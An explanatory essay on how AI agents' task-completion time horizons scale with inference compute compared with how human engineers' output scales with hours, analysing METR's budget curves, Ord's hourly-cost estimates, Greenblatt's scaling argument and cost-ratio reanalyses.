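# How AI performance grows with inference compute compared with how human performance grows with time

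## What is being compared: tokens for a model, hours for a person

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that are often about as long as a short word. The number of tokens it processes during a task is a rough measure of the computing used on that task. This computing is called inference compute, or test-time compute, and is separate from the computing used to train the model. More inference compute usually helps because the model can reason for longer, run a test, notice the mistake and try again. People also get more done when they have more time. How the two kinds of improvement compare matters for what AI work will cost and for how to interpret trends in AI ability. Researchers have studied this question using software tasks, simulated cyber attacks, mathematical puzzles and a contest to speed up a training program, with conflicting results.

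Suppose an engineer can just complete a programming task of a certain size in one hour, and a model can just complete it with 100,000 tokens. With ten hours, the engineer can complete a task about ten times as long, because a task's length here means the time it takes an engineer. If the model can complete that longer task with a million tokens, it scales as the engineer does, and at steady prices its work costs the same fraction of the engineer's wage however long the task. If a million tokens is only enough for tasks of four or five hours, the model's cost rises relative to the engineer's as tasks get longer, even if the model is far cheaper on the one-hour task.

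### What goes into a token budget

A token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use on one task before the experimenter stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on most of its tests and 100 million on a long simulated cyber attack. These totals include everything the model reads and writes, including its intermediate reasoning.

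Other studies count only output tokens, or convert everything into dollars, and these units are not interchangeable. A model that works in many steps may reread its earlier work at each step, so its total token count can grow faster than its output. Dollar figures can include costs unrelated to tokens, such as renting processors for experiments.

### The time horizon

The other axis is task length, and the usual scale for it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and defined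 each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For the other 21, they used estimates.

Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. The steepness β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × e^(−1.39/β), and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86.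 With that steepness, success would fall gradually, to roughly 35% on tasks twice as long as the 50% horizon and about one in eight on tasks ten times as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete or, as one of its inventors wrote for METR (2026), "the amount of serial human labor they can replace". It does not measure how long a model can keep working, and agents (models equipped with tools and left to work through many steps) usually finish much faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimates are also imprecise. The same article gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running list of results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks.

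METR's published horizons describe a model with plenty of tokens. Kwa and colleagues set their limits high enough for success to reach a plateau, where more tokens make no noticeable difference. Comparing models with people requires the horizon at each token budget. An analyst can get this by counting a run as a success only if it finished within C tokens, fitting the logistic curve again, and repeating this for other values of C. The result is a curve, H(C).

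### Why the engineer's line has a slope of one

The simplest candidate for such a curve is a power law:

H = H₀ × (C / C₀)^α

where H₀ is the horizon at some starting budget C₀. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log H = log H₀ + α × (log C − log C₀). That is the equation of a straight line, so a power law plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes is straight and its slope is α. Ten times the tokens multiplies the horizon by 10^α. Economists call α an elasticity: 1% more spending brings about α% more output.

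Many published charts use a logarithmic scale for compute but an ordinary percentage scale for the score. A straight line on such a chart means that each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points. METR's survey of capability metrics treats this "log-linear" pattern as separate from the power law, and the line does not give a value for α. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* also criticizes these charts, because they make it hard to distinguish the scaling of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 from brute force.

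The log-log line for a human engineer follows almost entirely from how task length is defined. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points out that human performance defines METR's vertical axis, so an eight-hour task naturally costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Any constant hourly cost gives a line of slope one on log-log axes. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the relationship exact by defining a task's length as the time in which a randomly chosen member of a reference group has a 50% chance of completing it. Under that definition, doubling the time doubles the length of task people can complete at that success rate, regardless of human psychology.

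Real data follow this pattern a little less closely, hence "almost by definition". Kwa and colleagues paid people for up to eight hours per task, so one would expect a human horizon of around eight hours, but when fitted in the same way as the models' horizons, it was about an hour and a half. The researchers attribute much of this gap to their payment scheme, which rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to something else. If the shortfall were the same factor at every task length, the human line would be lower but have the same slope. On the longer tasks, though, the success rate was often under 50%, and the official task lengths come only from the people who succeeded, so the line for actual engineers may well fall somewhat below a straight line at the far end.

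The hours also depend on which engineers are timed. On a few issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A constant factor would again shift the line without changing its slope, but nobody has shown that the factor is constant over long tasks.

### Tasks with a score and no finish line

All of this assumes a task that one either completes or doesn't. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants rewrite a training program so that a small language model reaches a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Because the score improves with effort, the contest can't be labeled a ten-hour task, and the human curve has to be measured.

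METR (2026) estimated that curve from interviews with two prolific contributors and a language model's assessment of the effort behind each submission. Early in the contest, a 1% speedup cost around $200 of labour. Later it cost around $2,500, or about 16 hours of work. Part of the increase arises because the early entrants mostly borrowed techniques from other people, whose development time isn't counted. But the contributors also said that fewer ideas remained, and that their own growing skill and better tools roughly made up for this.

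After the early phase, each 1% gain took a fairly steady amount of work, about 16 hours. Whether returns diminished depends on the units. A 1% gain is 1.8 seconds on a three-minute run but 0.9 seconds on a 90-second run, so the same 16 hours saved half as many seconds. On a continuous score, a human exponent has no natural value of one, because it changes depending on whether the score is expressed in seconds, percentages or logarithms.

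Measuring scores in human time makes the human line straight again. METR's survey describes a metric that converts an agent's score into the spending at which a person would reach the same score. If the unit is time, a person who works for ten hours scores ten hours on any task. Returns still diminish in the raw score, so each extra hour on the new scale stands for a smaller improvement. This is probably the better scale for comparing models with people. A model's exponent below one then means that its returns diminish faster than people's do, whereas on the raw score it could simply mean that further improvement gets harder for everybody. Kwa and colleagues used a cruder version for seven machine-learning problems with continuous scores. They labelled each problem as eight hours long and passed a model if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

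### Two exponents that point in opposite directions

The power α in H = H₀ × (C / C₀)^α is the horizon exponent. It belongs to the question of how long a task a model can do on a given budget. One can also start from the task and ask how many tokens the model needs for it:

C = a × t^b

Here t is the time a person needs in hours, a is the number of tokens the model needs for a one-hour task, and b is the exponent that describes how the number of tokens grows with t. METR's survey makes the same distinction between the score reached at a fixed expenditure and the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score.

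α and b are easy to confuse because an α below one and a b above one both mean that people scale better than the model. An α of 1.5 would mean that the model scales better than people, which would be remarkable, whereas a b of 1.5 would mean that models need disproportionately more compute for long tasks.

In an idealised case, each exponent determines the other. Suppose that every task has a token threshold, that the model always fails below it and always succeeds above it, and that the threshold for a task of t hours is a × t^b. With a budget of C, the longest task the model can complete satisfies a × t^b = C, so t = (C / a)^(1/b). This t is the horizon, so the horizon grows as C^(1/b), and α = 1/b. The exponent stays the same if thresholds vary among tasks of the same length, provided they vary by the same proportions at every length, because the 50% horizon then follows the median threshold.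 Tasks that the model cannot solve at any budget can lower α without affecting an estimate of b based on solved tasks, which is one reason measured values of α and 1/b differ.

The model that needs 100,000 tokens for a one-hour task has a horizon exponent of 1/1.5, or two thirds, if its token use grows as task length to the power of 1.5 (an invented exponent).

| Multiple of the starting budget | Model's tokens | Longest task for the model | Longest task for the engineer |
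|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 10 | 1 million | 4.6 hours | 10 hours |
| 100 | 10 million | 21.5 hours | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |

To do the ten-hour task the model needs 10^1.5, or about 32, times its starting budget, which is 3.2 million tokens.

The model can still be much cheaper than the engineer. If a million tokens cost $10 and an hour of the engineer's time costs $150, the one-hour task costs $1 with the model and $150 with the engineer, a ratio of 1 to 150. The 100-hour task costs $1,000 with the model and $15,000 with the engineer, a ratio of 1 to 15. The ratio grows as t^(b−1), which here is the square root of t, so the costs become equal at 22,500 hours, more than ten years of full-time work. If b were 2, they would become equal at 150 hours, about a month. The break-even point depends as much on the starting ratio as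 on the exponent.

A single exponent may also be the wrong description. Redwood Research expects a model's curve to begin near the human slope of one and then level off. In fields where answers are easy to check, it thinks there may be a long middle stretch in which eight times the compute doubles the horizon. That would make α one third there (log 2 / log 8), though this is a guess, not a measurement. Cunningham (2026) says in *Expenditure on Agents* that, broadly, an agent can either do a task more cheaply than a person or cannot do it at all, with few tasks in between. If that is right, α might be close to one over the cheap range and close to zero after it, and a line fitted through both would give an intermediate value that is accurate for neither.

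### One engineer, a team, or a relay

So far, the person in this comparison has been a single engineer given more hours. Redwood Research makes the same simplification, which it acknowledges in a footnote. This is realistic for tasks that take a day or a week, but less realistic for longer ones. METR's tasks are all self-contained, whereas METR describes most jobs that take people months as needing collaboration. The thousand-hour point on the engineer's line may therefore describe work that hardly anyone does alone.

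A team's effort is measured in person-hours, but ten people working a hundred hours each may get more or less done than one person working a thousand, because specialists save labour while meetings and handovers use it up. If the length of a task still means the time one person would take, the team's line need not have a slope of one. Redefining length as the person-hours a competent team needs would make the slope one again, by definition.

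The third comparator is any number of people who each work for a short time and then hand over to the next. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists one such experiment, called relay programming, on puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of math problems meant to be solved by computer. Each player might get ten minutes with the puzzle and the notes of earlier players. A player who inherits ten pages of notes can spend the whole turn reading them. Extra players stop helping at some point on problems that don't split into ten-minute pieces, so the human curve plateaus there too.

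A model can only hold a limited amount of text in view at once. In the set-up of McFadyen and colleagues, whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary written by the model replaced the earlier steps. A long run like this resembles a relay of engineers who leave notes for each other, and a model with an α well below one against a single engineer might keep up with such a relay. For questions of cost, the single engineer is still the better comparison, because an employer can hire one person for a month and has no reason to hire four thousand people for a few minutes each. The relay is more useful for working out why a model's curve bends.

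### One long run or many short ones

A model can use its tokens on one long attempt or on several separate ones. McFadyen and colleagues call the first approach serial and the second parallel. To compare them at equal cost, they gave a fixed total either to one run or in equal shares to two, five or ten runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

At the largest budgets, ten short runs beat one long run on all five benchmarks, averaged over six models. Ten short runs raised the solve rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The gain on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro was just as small. Splitting the tokens into ten runs began to help at a total of around 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam and 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, which makes sense if each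 attempt needs a certain length to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with ten short runs on FrontierMath, though that test had only twelve problems.

Counting ten attempts as a success if any one of them is right assumes that there is a way to pick out the right answer. Software tests can do this for code, but it is much harder for a medical question.

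Parallel attempts also help less than a model's horizon might suggest. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at these tasks, ten attempts would almost never all fail. But retries help only with the mixed third, so if the failures are as consistent as they look, even a great many attempts would leave the success rate near two thirds. Similarly, if agents in the NanoGPT contest can find only certain kinds of improvement, as METR suggests, a second run mostly looks for what the first has already found, so two runs produce less than twice the gain of one.

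METR counts work as a long task only if later steps depend on earlier ones, as when debugging a system where every fix exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could solve them in parallel. The horizon exponent therefore mainly concerns serial work, although parallel attempts can be one way to use compute on it.

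Even for serial work, an experimenter can draw the curve either by recording the progress of one long run at each point or by starting separate runs with different budgets. According to METR's survey, the two methods agree only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how much of its budget it expects to have left. An engineer with a week plans differently from one with a day, and a model told its budget might do the same, though the size of this effect in practice is unclear.

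## METR's software tasks: how each model's time horizon rises with its budget

METR's 2025 evaluation report on OpenAI's GPT-5 includes a chart of H(C) with a curve for each of several models and one for people. It plots the 50% time horizon against the money spent on tokens for each task, both on logarithmic scales. The human curve climbs steadily, while the models' curves all rise and then flatten out. In December 2025 Ord used this chart to estimate the cost of an hour's worth of AI work. His figures also give a rough value of α, but the chart is limited as evidence about scaling because METR drew it for another purpose.

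### How METR made the chart

METR ran each model with one fixed limit rather than starting separate runs for each budget. For each cost on the axis, it then counted attempts that had not finished by that point as failures. A run that submits a correct answer after spending $3 counts as a failure at $1 and a success at $3 and above, while a run that submits a wrong answer counts as a failure at every cost. In effect, the curve shows how much the successful runs had spent when they submitted.

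The aim was to check whether each model had enough tokens to reach its plateau. Ord asked METR for its cost data, but he says the total spending is sometimes barely enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more than necessary. He couldn't use the totals to work out what a given horizon costs, so he turned to the chart.

### Sweet spots and saturation points

Ord defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by that horizon in human hours. If a model has a two-hour horizon and needs $20 to reach it, its hourly cost is $10.

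Each line of slope one on the chart represents a constant hourly cost, as the engineer's line does, and lines further to the left represent lower costs. For each model, Ord drew the lowest-cost line that touches the model's curve, and he calls the point of contact the sweet spot. Up to that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, so the hourly cost falls, and after it the hourly cost rises.

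The sweet spot is the point where the average return per dollar is highest. He describes it as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, but the return on the next dollar starts to fall a little earlier. This hardly matters for the comparison with people, because the model's slope still drops below the human slope of one at the sweet spot.

Ord puts the start of the plateau, or saturation point, where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. There the horizon grows only as the 1/10th power of cost, so spending 10% more lengthens it by about 1%, and doubling it at that rate would take about a thousand (2^10) times the money. The saturation point has no natural definition like the sweet spot's, and Ord admits that his choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, though it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

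These are the hourly costs he read off the chart. OpenAI made o3, a reasoning model that preceded GPT-5, and xAI made Grok 4.

| | Lower on the curve | Higher on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 (sweet spot) | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 (sweet spot) | $13 (start of the final plateau) |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| Human engineer | $120 at best | about the same |

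At its full horizon, o3 looks almost three times as expensive as the engineer, and it fails half the time.

Ord then compared different models, rather than one model at different budgets. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both their sweet spots and their saturation points, although the correlation at the sweet spots was weak. He took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and practical use of AI agents will fall further behind that trend. He lists plotting hourly cost against release date as work still to be done.

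### A slope from the GPT-5 figures

Ord's two figures for GPT-5 are enough for a rough α. At $13 an hour, a 45-minute task costs $9.75. At $120 an hour, a two-hour task costs $240. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.67 while the cost grew by a factor of 24.6, so

α = log 2.67 / log 24.6 ≈ 0.31.

Over this range, GPT-5's time horizon roughly doubled when its budget rose tenfold, whereas ten times the wages would pay for an engineer to work on a task ten times as long. The GPT-5 figure is an average over a curve whose slope changes, and it is based on only two points, which Ord read off a logarithmic chart.

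His figures for Grok 4 don't include the horizons at its two points, but they show that its hourly cost rose about 32-fold between them. The total cost is the hourly cost times the horizon, so if the horizon tripled, the total cost rose about 97-fold and α was 0.24. Even if the horizon grew tenfold, α was only 0.4, which is again far below the human slope.

Ord was puzzled by how expensive the OpenAI models looked compared with those from Anthropic and xAI. METR seems to have estimated their prices based on o1, an older model, and he suspected that the true costs were several times lower. Lowering every price by the same factor would not change α. If the prices were all five times too high, the two GPT-5 tasks would cost $1.95 and $48, still a ratio of 24.6. On logarithmic axes, the curve would shift left without changing shape.

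The hourly costs do change, to $2.60 and $24, both well below the engineer's $120. So the pricing problem undermines the claim that some models cost about as much as people, which Ord advises against relying on too heavily. It also weakens the comparison between models, because o3 and GPT-5 combine long horizons with high estimated prices.

An error that grew with the length of the run would distort α more, and the treatment of repeated text could cause such an error. An agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts, and most providers charge less for text that the model has just processed. METR's David Rein said in a podcast interview recorded in September 2025 (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that this discount helps "quite a bit" and makes exact costs hard to state. Agents reread more in long runs than in short ones. If the chart leaves out the discount, and this doubles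 the apparent cost of the two-hour point relative to the 45-minute point, the correct α is 0.39.

Rein's impression of costs was also quite different from what the chart suggests. METR was then using a limit of about 8 million tokens, and he thought that at this limit, using a model for the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert, though he did not have exact figures to hand.

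The time horizons on the vertical axis are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and revised some of the old ones, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a weaker model from Anthropic, rose by only 7%, from 56 to 60 minutes. Raising all horizons by the same percentage would not have changed α, but here the longer horizon rose by a larger percentage. If GPT-5's 45-minute point rose by 7% and its two-hour point by 55%, with costs unchanged, α would be 0.42. Nobody has redrawn Ord's analysis this way, and GPT-5 on a small budget may not resemble Sonnet 3.7, but the example illustrates how much the choice of tasks could matter. Any value between about 0.3 and 0.4 seems compatible with the chart so far.

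### Stopping early and planning for a small budget

Some of the curves are much steeper before their sweet spots, with slopes of perhaps five or more when read by eye. Taken literally, a slope of five means that doubling a small budget multiplies the horizon by 32, which is far better than any person could do.

Much of this probably comes from the method. METR tells its agents how many tokens they may use, so an agent given millions may explore the files, write tests and check its answer twice before submitting. If the count stops at $1, a run that hasn't submitted by then is scored as a failure, although the same model might have submitted a decent answer for 80 cents if it had been told its budget was $1.

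So the chart probably understates what models can do on small budgets. The sweet spots may lie at lower costs than Ord found, and the increasing returns below them are also in doubt. A model's curve might then start near the human slope of one, as Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, expects. But models would still scale poorly at larger budgets. Using small budgets better would make a model cheaper, but it would also make its improvement with larger budgets look smaller. If GPT-5 could have completed one-hour tasks by planning for a budget of $9.75, while still needing $240 for two-hour tasks, α would fall from 0.31 to 0.22.

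The curves may also be steep because equal ratios of human time don't always correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model whose budget is just large enough for three-minute tasks may need only slightly more for most 30-minute tasks, so its curve would rise steeply. GPT-5's two points lie above the flat region, so the estimate of 0.31 does not depend on that region.

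### The upticks at the end

Several curves stay almost flat and then jump just before the budget runs out. METR explains in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI coding model, that agents receive a reminder to submit their solution when they are nearly out of tokens. Some agents evidently had a correct or nearly correct solution but had not yet submitted it.

Ord interprets the upticks as evidence that the models were still making progress during the apparent plateau. They may equally have finished much earlier and spent the rest of the budget checking their work. We can't tell which from the chart, because a solution counts only once the model submits it. Either way, the models could probably have reached at least some of the final horizon with less than the full budget. If GPT-5 could have reached two hours for $120 rather than $240, α would be 0.39. This correction is in the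 opposite direction to the one for planning, and I know of no reason why the two should cancel.

The upticks affect the saturation points most, because when a curve is flat only until the model submits, it is unclear where its plateau begins. METR originally published the chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 too soon.

### A spending limit is not a price

The most serious objection to the hourly costs is that Ord's method divides C, the budget limit on the chart, by the 50% horizon, as if a task at the horizon used up the whole budget. The same limit applies to every task, and most runs finish well below it.

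A later reanalysis of METR's data on individual runs found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but its fitted horizon reached that range only once the spending limit exceeded $10. This gap arises because METR fits a single logistic curve to tasks of all lengths. A success on an eight-hour task shifts the whole curve to the right and so lengthens the 50% horizon, even if that horizon is only two hours. Above about $10, most of the growth in GPT-5's horizon came from expensive successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a very long task by the length of a much shorter one.

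Across the models in the reanalysis, this overstated the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error differs between models by up to a factor of seven, it can change their ranking and could easily create a rising trend in hourly costs by accident. The objection therefore affects both Ord's claim that models were approaching human prices and his claim that hourly costs were rising.

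This doesn't change α, provided that C means a spending limit. GPT-5's horizon did grow slowly as METR's cut-off rose. But we can't use an α of 0.31 to work out how much an employer would actually spend. An employer who raises the limit from $10 to $240 pays more only on the runs that go over $10, so the average cost per task may rise far less than 24-fold.

Counting only successful runs also understates the cost of each success, because failed runs cost money too. At the 50% horizon, an employer who retried until a run succeeded would need two attempts on average, assuming the attempts were independent. This would roughly double the cost per success if failed runs cost the same as successful ones, and more than double it if failed runs tend to continue up to the limit.

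### Newer curves, in tokens

Since the GPT-5 chart, METR has published budget curves for a few later models. Its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max plots the horizon against tokens instead of dollars. This avoids guessing at prices, but METR warns that differences in how it ran the models can make comparisons of their absolute token use misleading. Part of the difference comes from the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and continue over many steps. One of METR's scaffolds generates several possible actions at each step, has other copies of the model rate them, and carries out only the best, so it uses many more tokens per step than a simple loop. If it multiplies token use by the same factor throughout a run, α doesn't change.

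Ord found the same correlation between horizon and token use on this chart. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller in tokens than in dollars, which supports his suspicion about the prices. Some of the curves also cross, with o1 doing better than the newer o3 and GPT-5 at small token budgets. This could mean the newer models are worse at short work or merely that they take longer to submit.

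GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a budget of 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had used up to then, and its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. METR observed that the model used the budget productively but made only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens. Over the 6.4-fold increase from 5 to 32 million, an α of 0.31 would lengthen the horizon by nearly 80%, and an α of 0.1 by about 20%. METR gives no figure for the gain, but "modest" sounds closer to 20%.

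A test in February 2026 was more informative because it used new runs with a larger budget. METR (2026) was comparing its own scaffolds with Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, and had given Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task. With Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The agent could see how many tokens it had left, so it could plan for the larger budget. In the preliminary result, the time horizon barely changed.

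Quadrupling the budget should have lengthened the horizon by about 50% if α were 0.31, and by 15% if it were 0.1. A gain of 15% would be hard to detect, because when METR reran five models on the same tasks with new testing software, some of the horizons shifted by more than that. A gain of 50% would have been easier to notice, so α was probably well below 0.3 for this model and scaffold between 8 and 32 million tokens. The end of a truncated curve can therefore mislead in either direction. Upticks suggest that a flat curve can hide progress, but here the curve still seemed to be rising and a larger budget barely lengthened the horizon. Perhaps the agent had spread its work over the tokens it had.

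Some of the flattening may come from flawed tasks. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. Excluding them raised the final model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A larger budget does not help a model solve a broken task, so such tasks flatten the curve of any model that has already solved most of the others.

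The task collection also limits how long a horizon METR can measure. METR calculated that a hypothetical agent matching the best real agent's performance on each task would have a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15.5 without the problematic tasks. The enlarged 2026 collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has human completion times for only five of them and estimates the rest. METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, so for a model near that mark, a flat budget curve could mean that the model has stopped improving with a larger budget or that the collection lacks suitable tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so newer models are unlikely to make this problem disappear.

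## What solved software tasks cost compared with people

METR publishes the number of tokens each run used as well as the limit it ran under, so analysts can compare the actual cost of a solved task, rather than the spending limit, with what a person would be paid for the same work. The comparison gives a rough value for b, the exponent that relates tokens to task length. It is also relevant to a dispute about why the cost of running AI models has risen.

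### Larger tasks, or more spending on the same task

Models have used far more compute per task since reasoning models appeared. In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that this may be because models are completing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because models are using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task.

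Suppose an engineer costs $150 an hour and a model solves one-hour tasks for $3, or 2% of the engineer's cost. If the next model solves ten-hour tasks for $30, it still costs 2% as much as the engineer. Later models could repeat this indefinitely without becoming too expensive. But if the next model solves two-hour tasks for $60, it costs 20% as much as the engineer, and another step like that would make it cost twice as much as the engineer. Greenblatt uses "inference scaling" only for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human cost, because developers can't keep repeating them.

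Spending on inference can rise because tasks get longer or because models use more compute on the same work. These causes are easy to separate on a fixed set of questions, since the questions don't get longer. An analysis of benchmark prices found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, went along with higher spending on inference, so those models were using more compute on the same work. METR's tasks vary in length and newer models solve longer ones, so the models' costs have to be compared with what people would cost on the same tasks.

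### Greenblatt's invented curves

Greenblatt illustrated his argument with made-up curves of the time horizon against the budget. The curves follow the human slope at first and then flatten. Those for more capable models lie slightly further left and stay straight for longer. He expects the straight section because larger tasks take more work. For example, a model can't write a software project in fewer tokens than the shortest version of the code. It could in principle answer a mathematics problem with a single number, but he expects roughly linear growth there too.

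He then redrew the curves with cost as a fraction of human cost on the horizontal axis. The straight stretch becomes nearly vertical, because the horizon grows while the fraction hardly changes. After the bend, the fraction rises and the curve leans to the right. If the horizon H grows as C^α, where C is the cost, the fraction grows as H^(1/α − 1), which is constant when α is one.

Greenblatt's guess that α is 1/3 applies to domains where answers are easy to check, such as speeding up a program or writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Each doubling of the horizon would then take eight times the compute and quadruple the cost relative to a person. A model that started at 3% of human cost would reach 12%, then 48%, then 192%, so it would become more expensive than the person during the third doubling. Greenblatt adds that returns could eventually become much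 worse, or that the curve could stop at some horizon. The guess is close to the slope of 0.31 from Ord's GPT-5 figures, but this may be a coincidence, because those figures come from a mixture of tasks and from runs that METR cut off after the fact.

The curves are invented, so they can't show where the bend comes. A commenter on the post argued that it comes earlier in ordinary engineering, where much of the work is finding out what the task is. An engineer who knows the code and its users can rule out most wrong approaches immediately, while a model without that knowledge uses tokens exploring them. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, so the bend may come later on them than in most jobs.

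In the comments on the Redwood Research post, Ord noted that a new model can have a higher hourly cost at its saturation point than the old model, even when its curve is better everywhere. Suppose the old model levels off at one-hour tasks for $5, while the new one does those tasks for $2 and levels off at four-hour tasks for $40. The hourly cost at the saturation point has doubled from $5 to $10, yet the new model is cheaper on every task the old one could do. Ord wasn't sure what to make of this, but it suggests that a rising hourly cost at the saturation point is a poor test of whether models are becoming worse value.

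Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of what people would cost. He thought the exceptions probably included some of the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

### Pricing individual runs

A reader of the post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons. Ord had already set out the arithmetic in his essay on hourly costs. If tasks get three times longer each year and costs also triple, AI work stays at the same multiple of human cost. The 2026 reanalysis of METR's runs that undercut Ord's hourly costs was inspired by Greenblatt's ideas and did this check in more detail.

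It uses the cost ratio, the cost of a run that solves a task divided by the cost of a person doing the same task. Kwa and colleagues had roughly estimated this ratio in 2025. They valued human work at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google L4 engineer divided by 2,000 hours, and found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth as much as a person.

The costs in the reanalysis are estimates, because METR's data give only the total number of tokens per run, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. The analyst multiplied each total by the simple average of the model's input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This is exact only if half of the tokens are output. For a model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the estimate is $6 per million, but the true figure would be $2.80 if 90%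 of the tokens were input. The estimates were reasonably close on a few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost.

Some prices were also substitutes. For example, OpenRouter had no price for o1-preview, so the analyst used o1's. OpenRouter's prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were twice Anthropic's own. Errors of this size matter for any one model, but they are small compared with the growth in task length from minutes to hours.

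For each model, the analyst found the median cost ratio across tasks the model had solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, these are tasks of about 95 to 155 minutes. The analyst weighted the median using METR's weights, which reduce the influence of large groups of similar tasks.

For the most capable recent models, the ratio was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons lengthened from minutes to hours. Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths did not change the trend. The cost of a solved task had therefore grown roughly in proportion to its length, as Greenblatt suspected. At the 80% horizon, where models solve most of the tasks, the ratios were also well below one and not rising. However, o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive than the other models.

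This comparison uses tasks near the limit of each model's ability. On a task of fixed length, the ratio probably falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* criticises Ord's comparison for including only models that were state of the art when released, since the price of a given level of capability drops rapidly afterwards. The price drops partly because developers can train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones.

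### What the 3% leaves out

The analyst excluded failed runs because a company could set a low spending limit and still get most of the successes. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but made little difference for most other models.

A company that uses a model still needs someone to do the tasks the model fails. METR's survey of capability metrics (2026) describes cost-of-pass, a measure devised by Erol and colleagues that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs 3% as much as a human and has a 50% chance of success, the cost-of-pass is 6% of the human cost. The cost-of-pass is infinite for a task the model always fails, so one version of the measure counts the cost of a model or a human expert, whichever is cheaper for each task.

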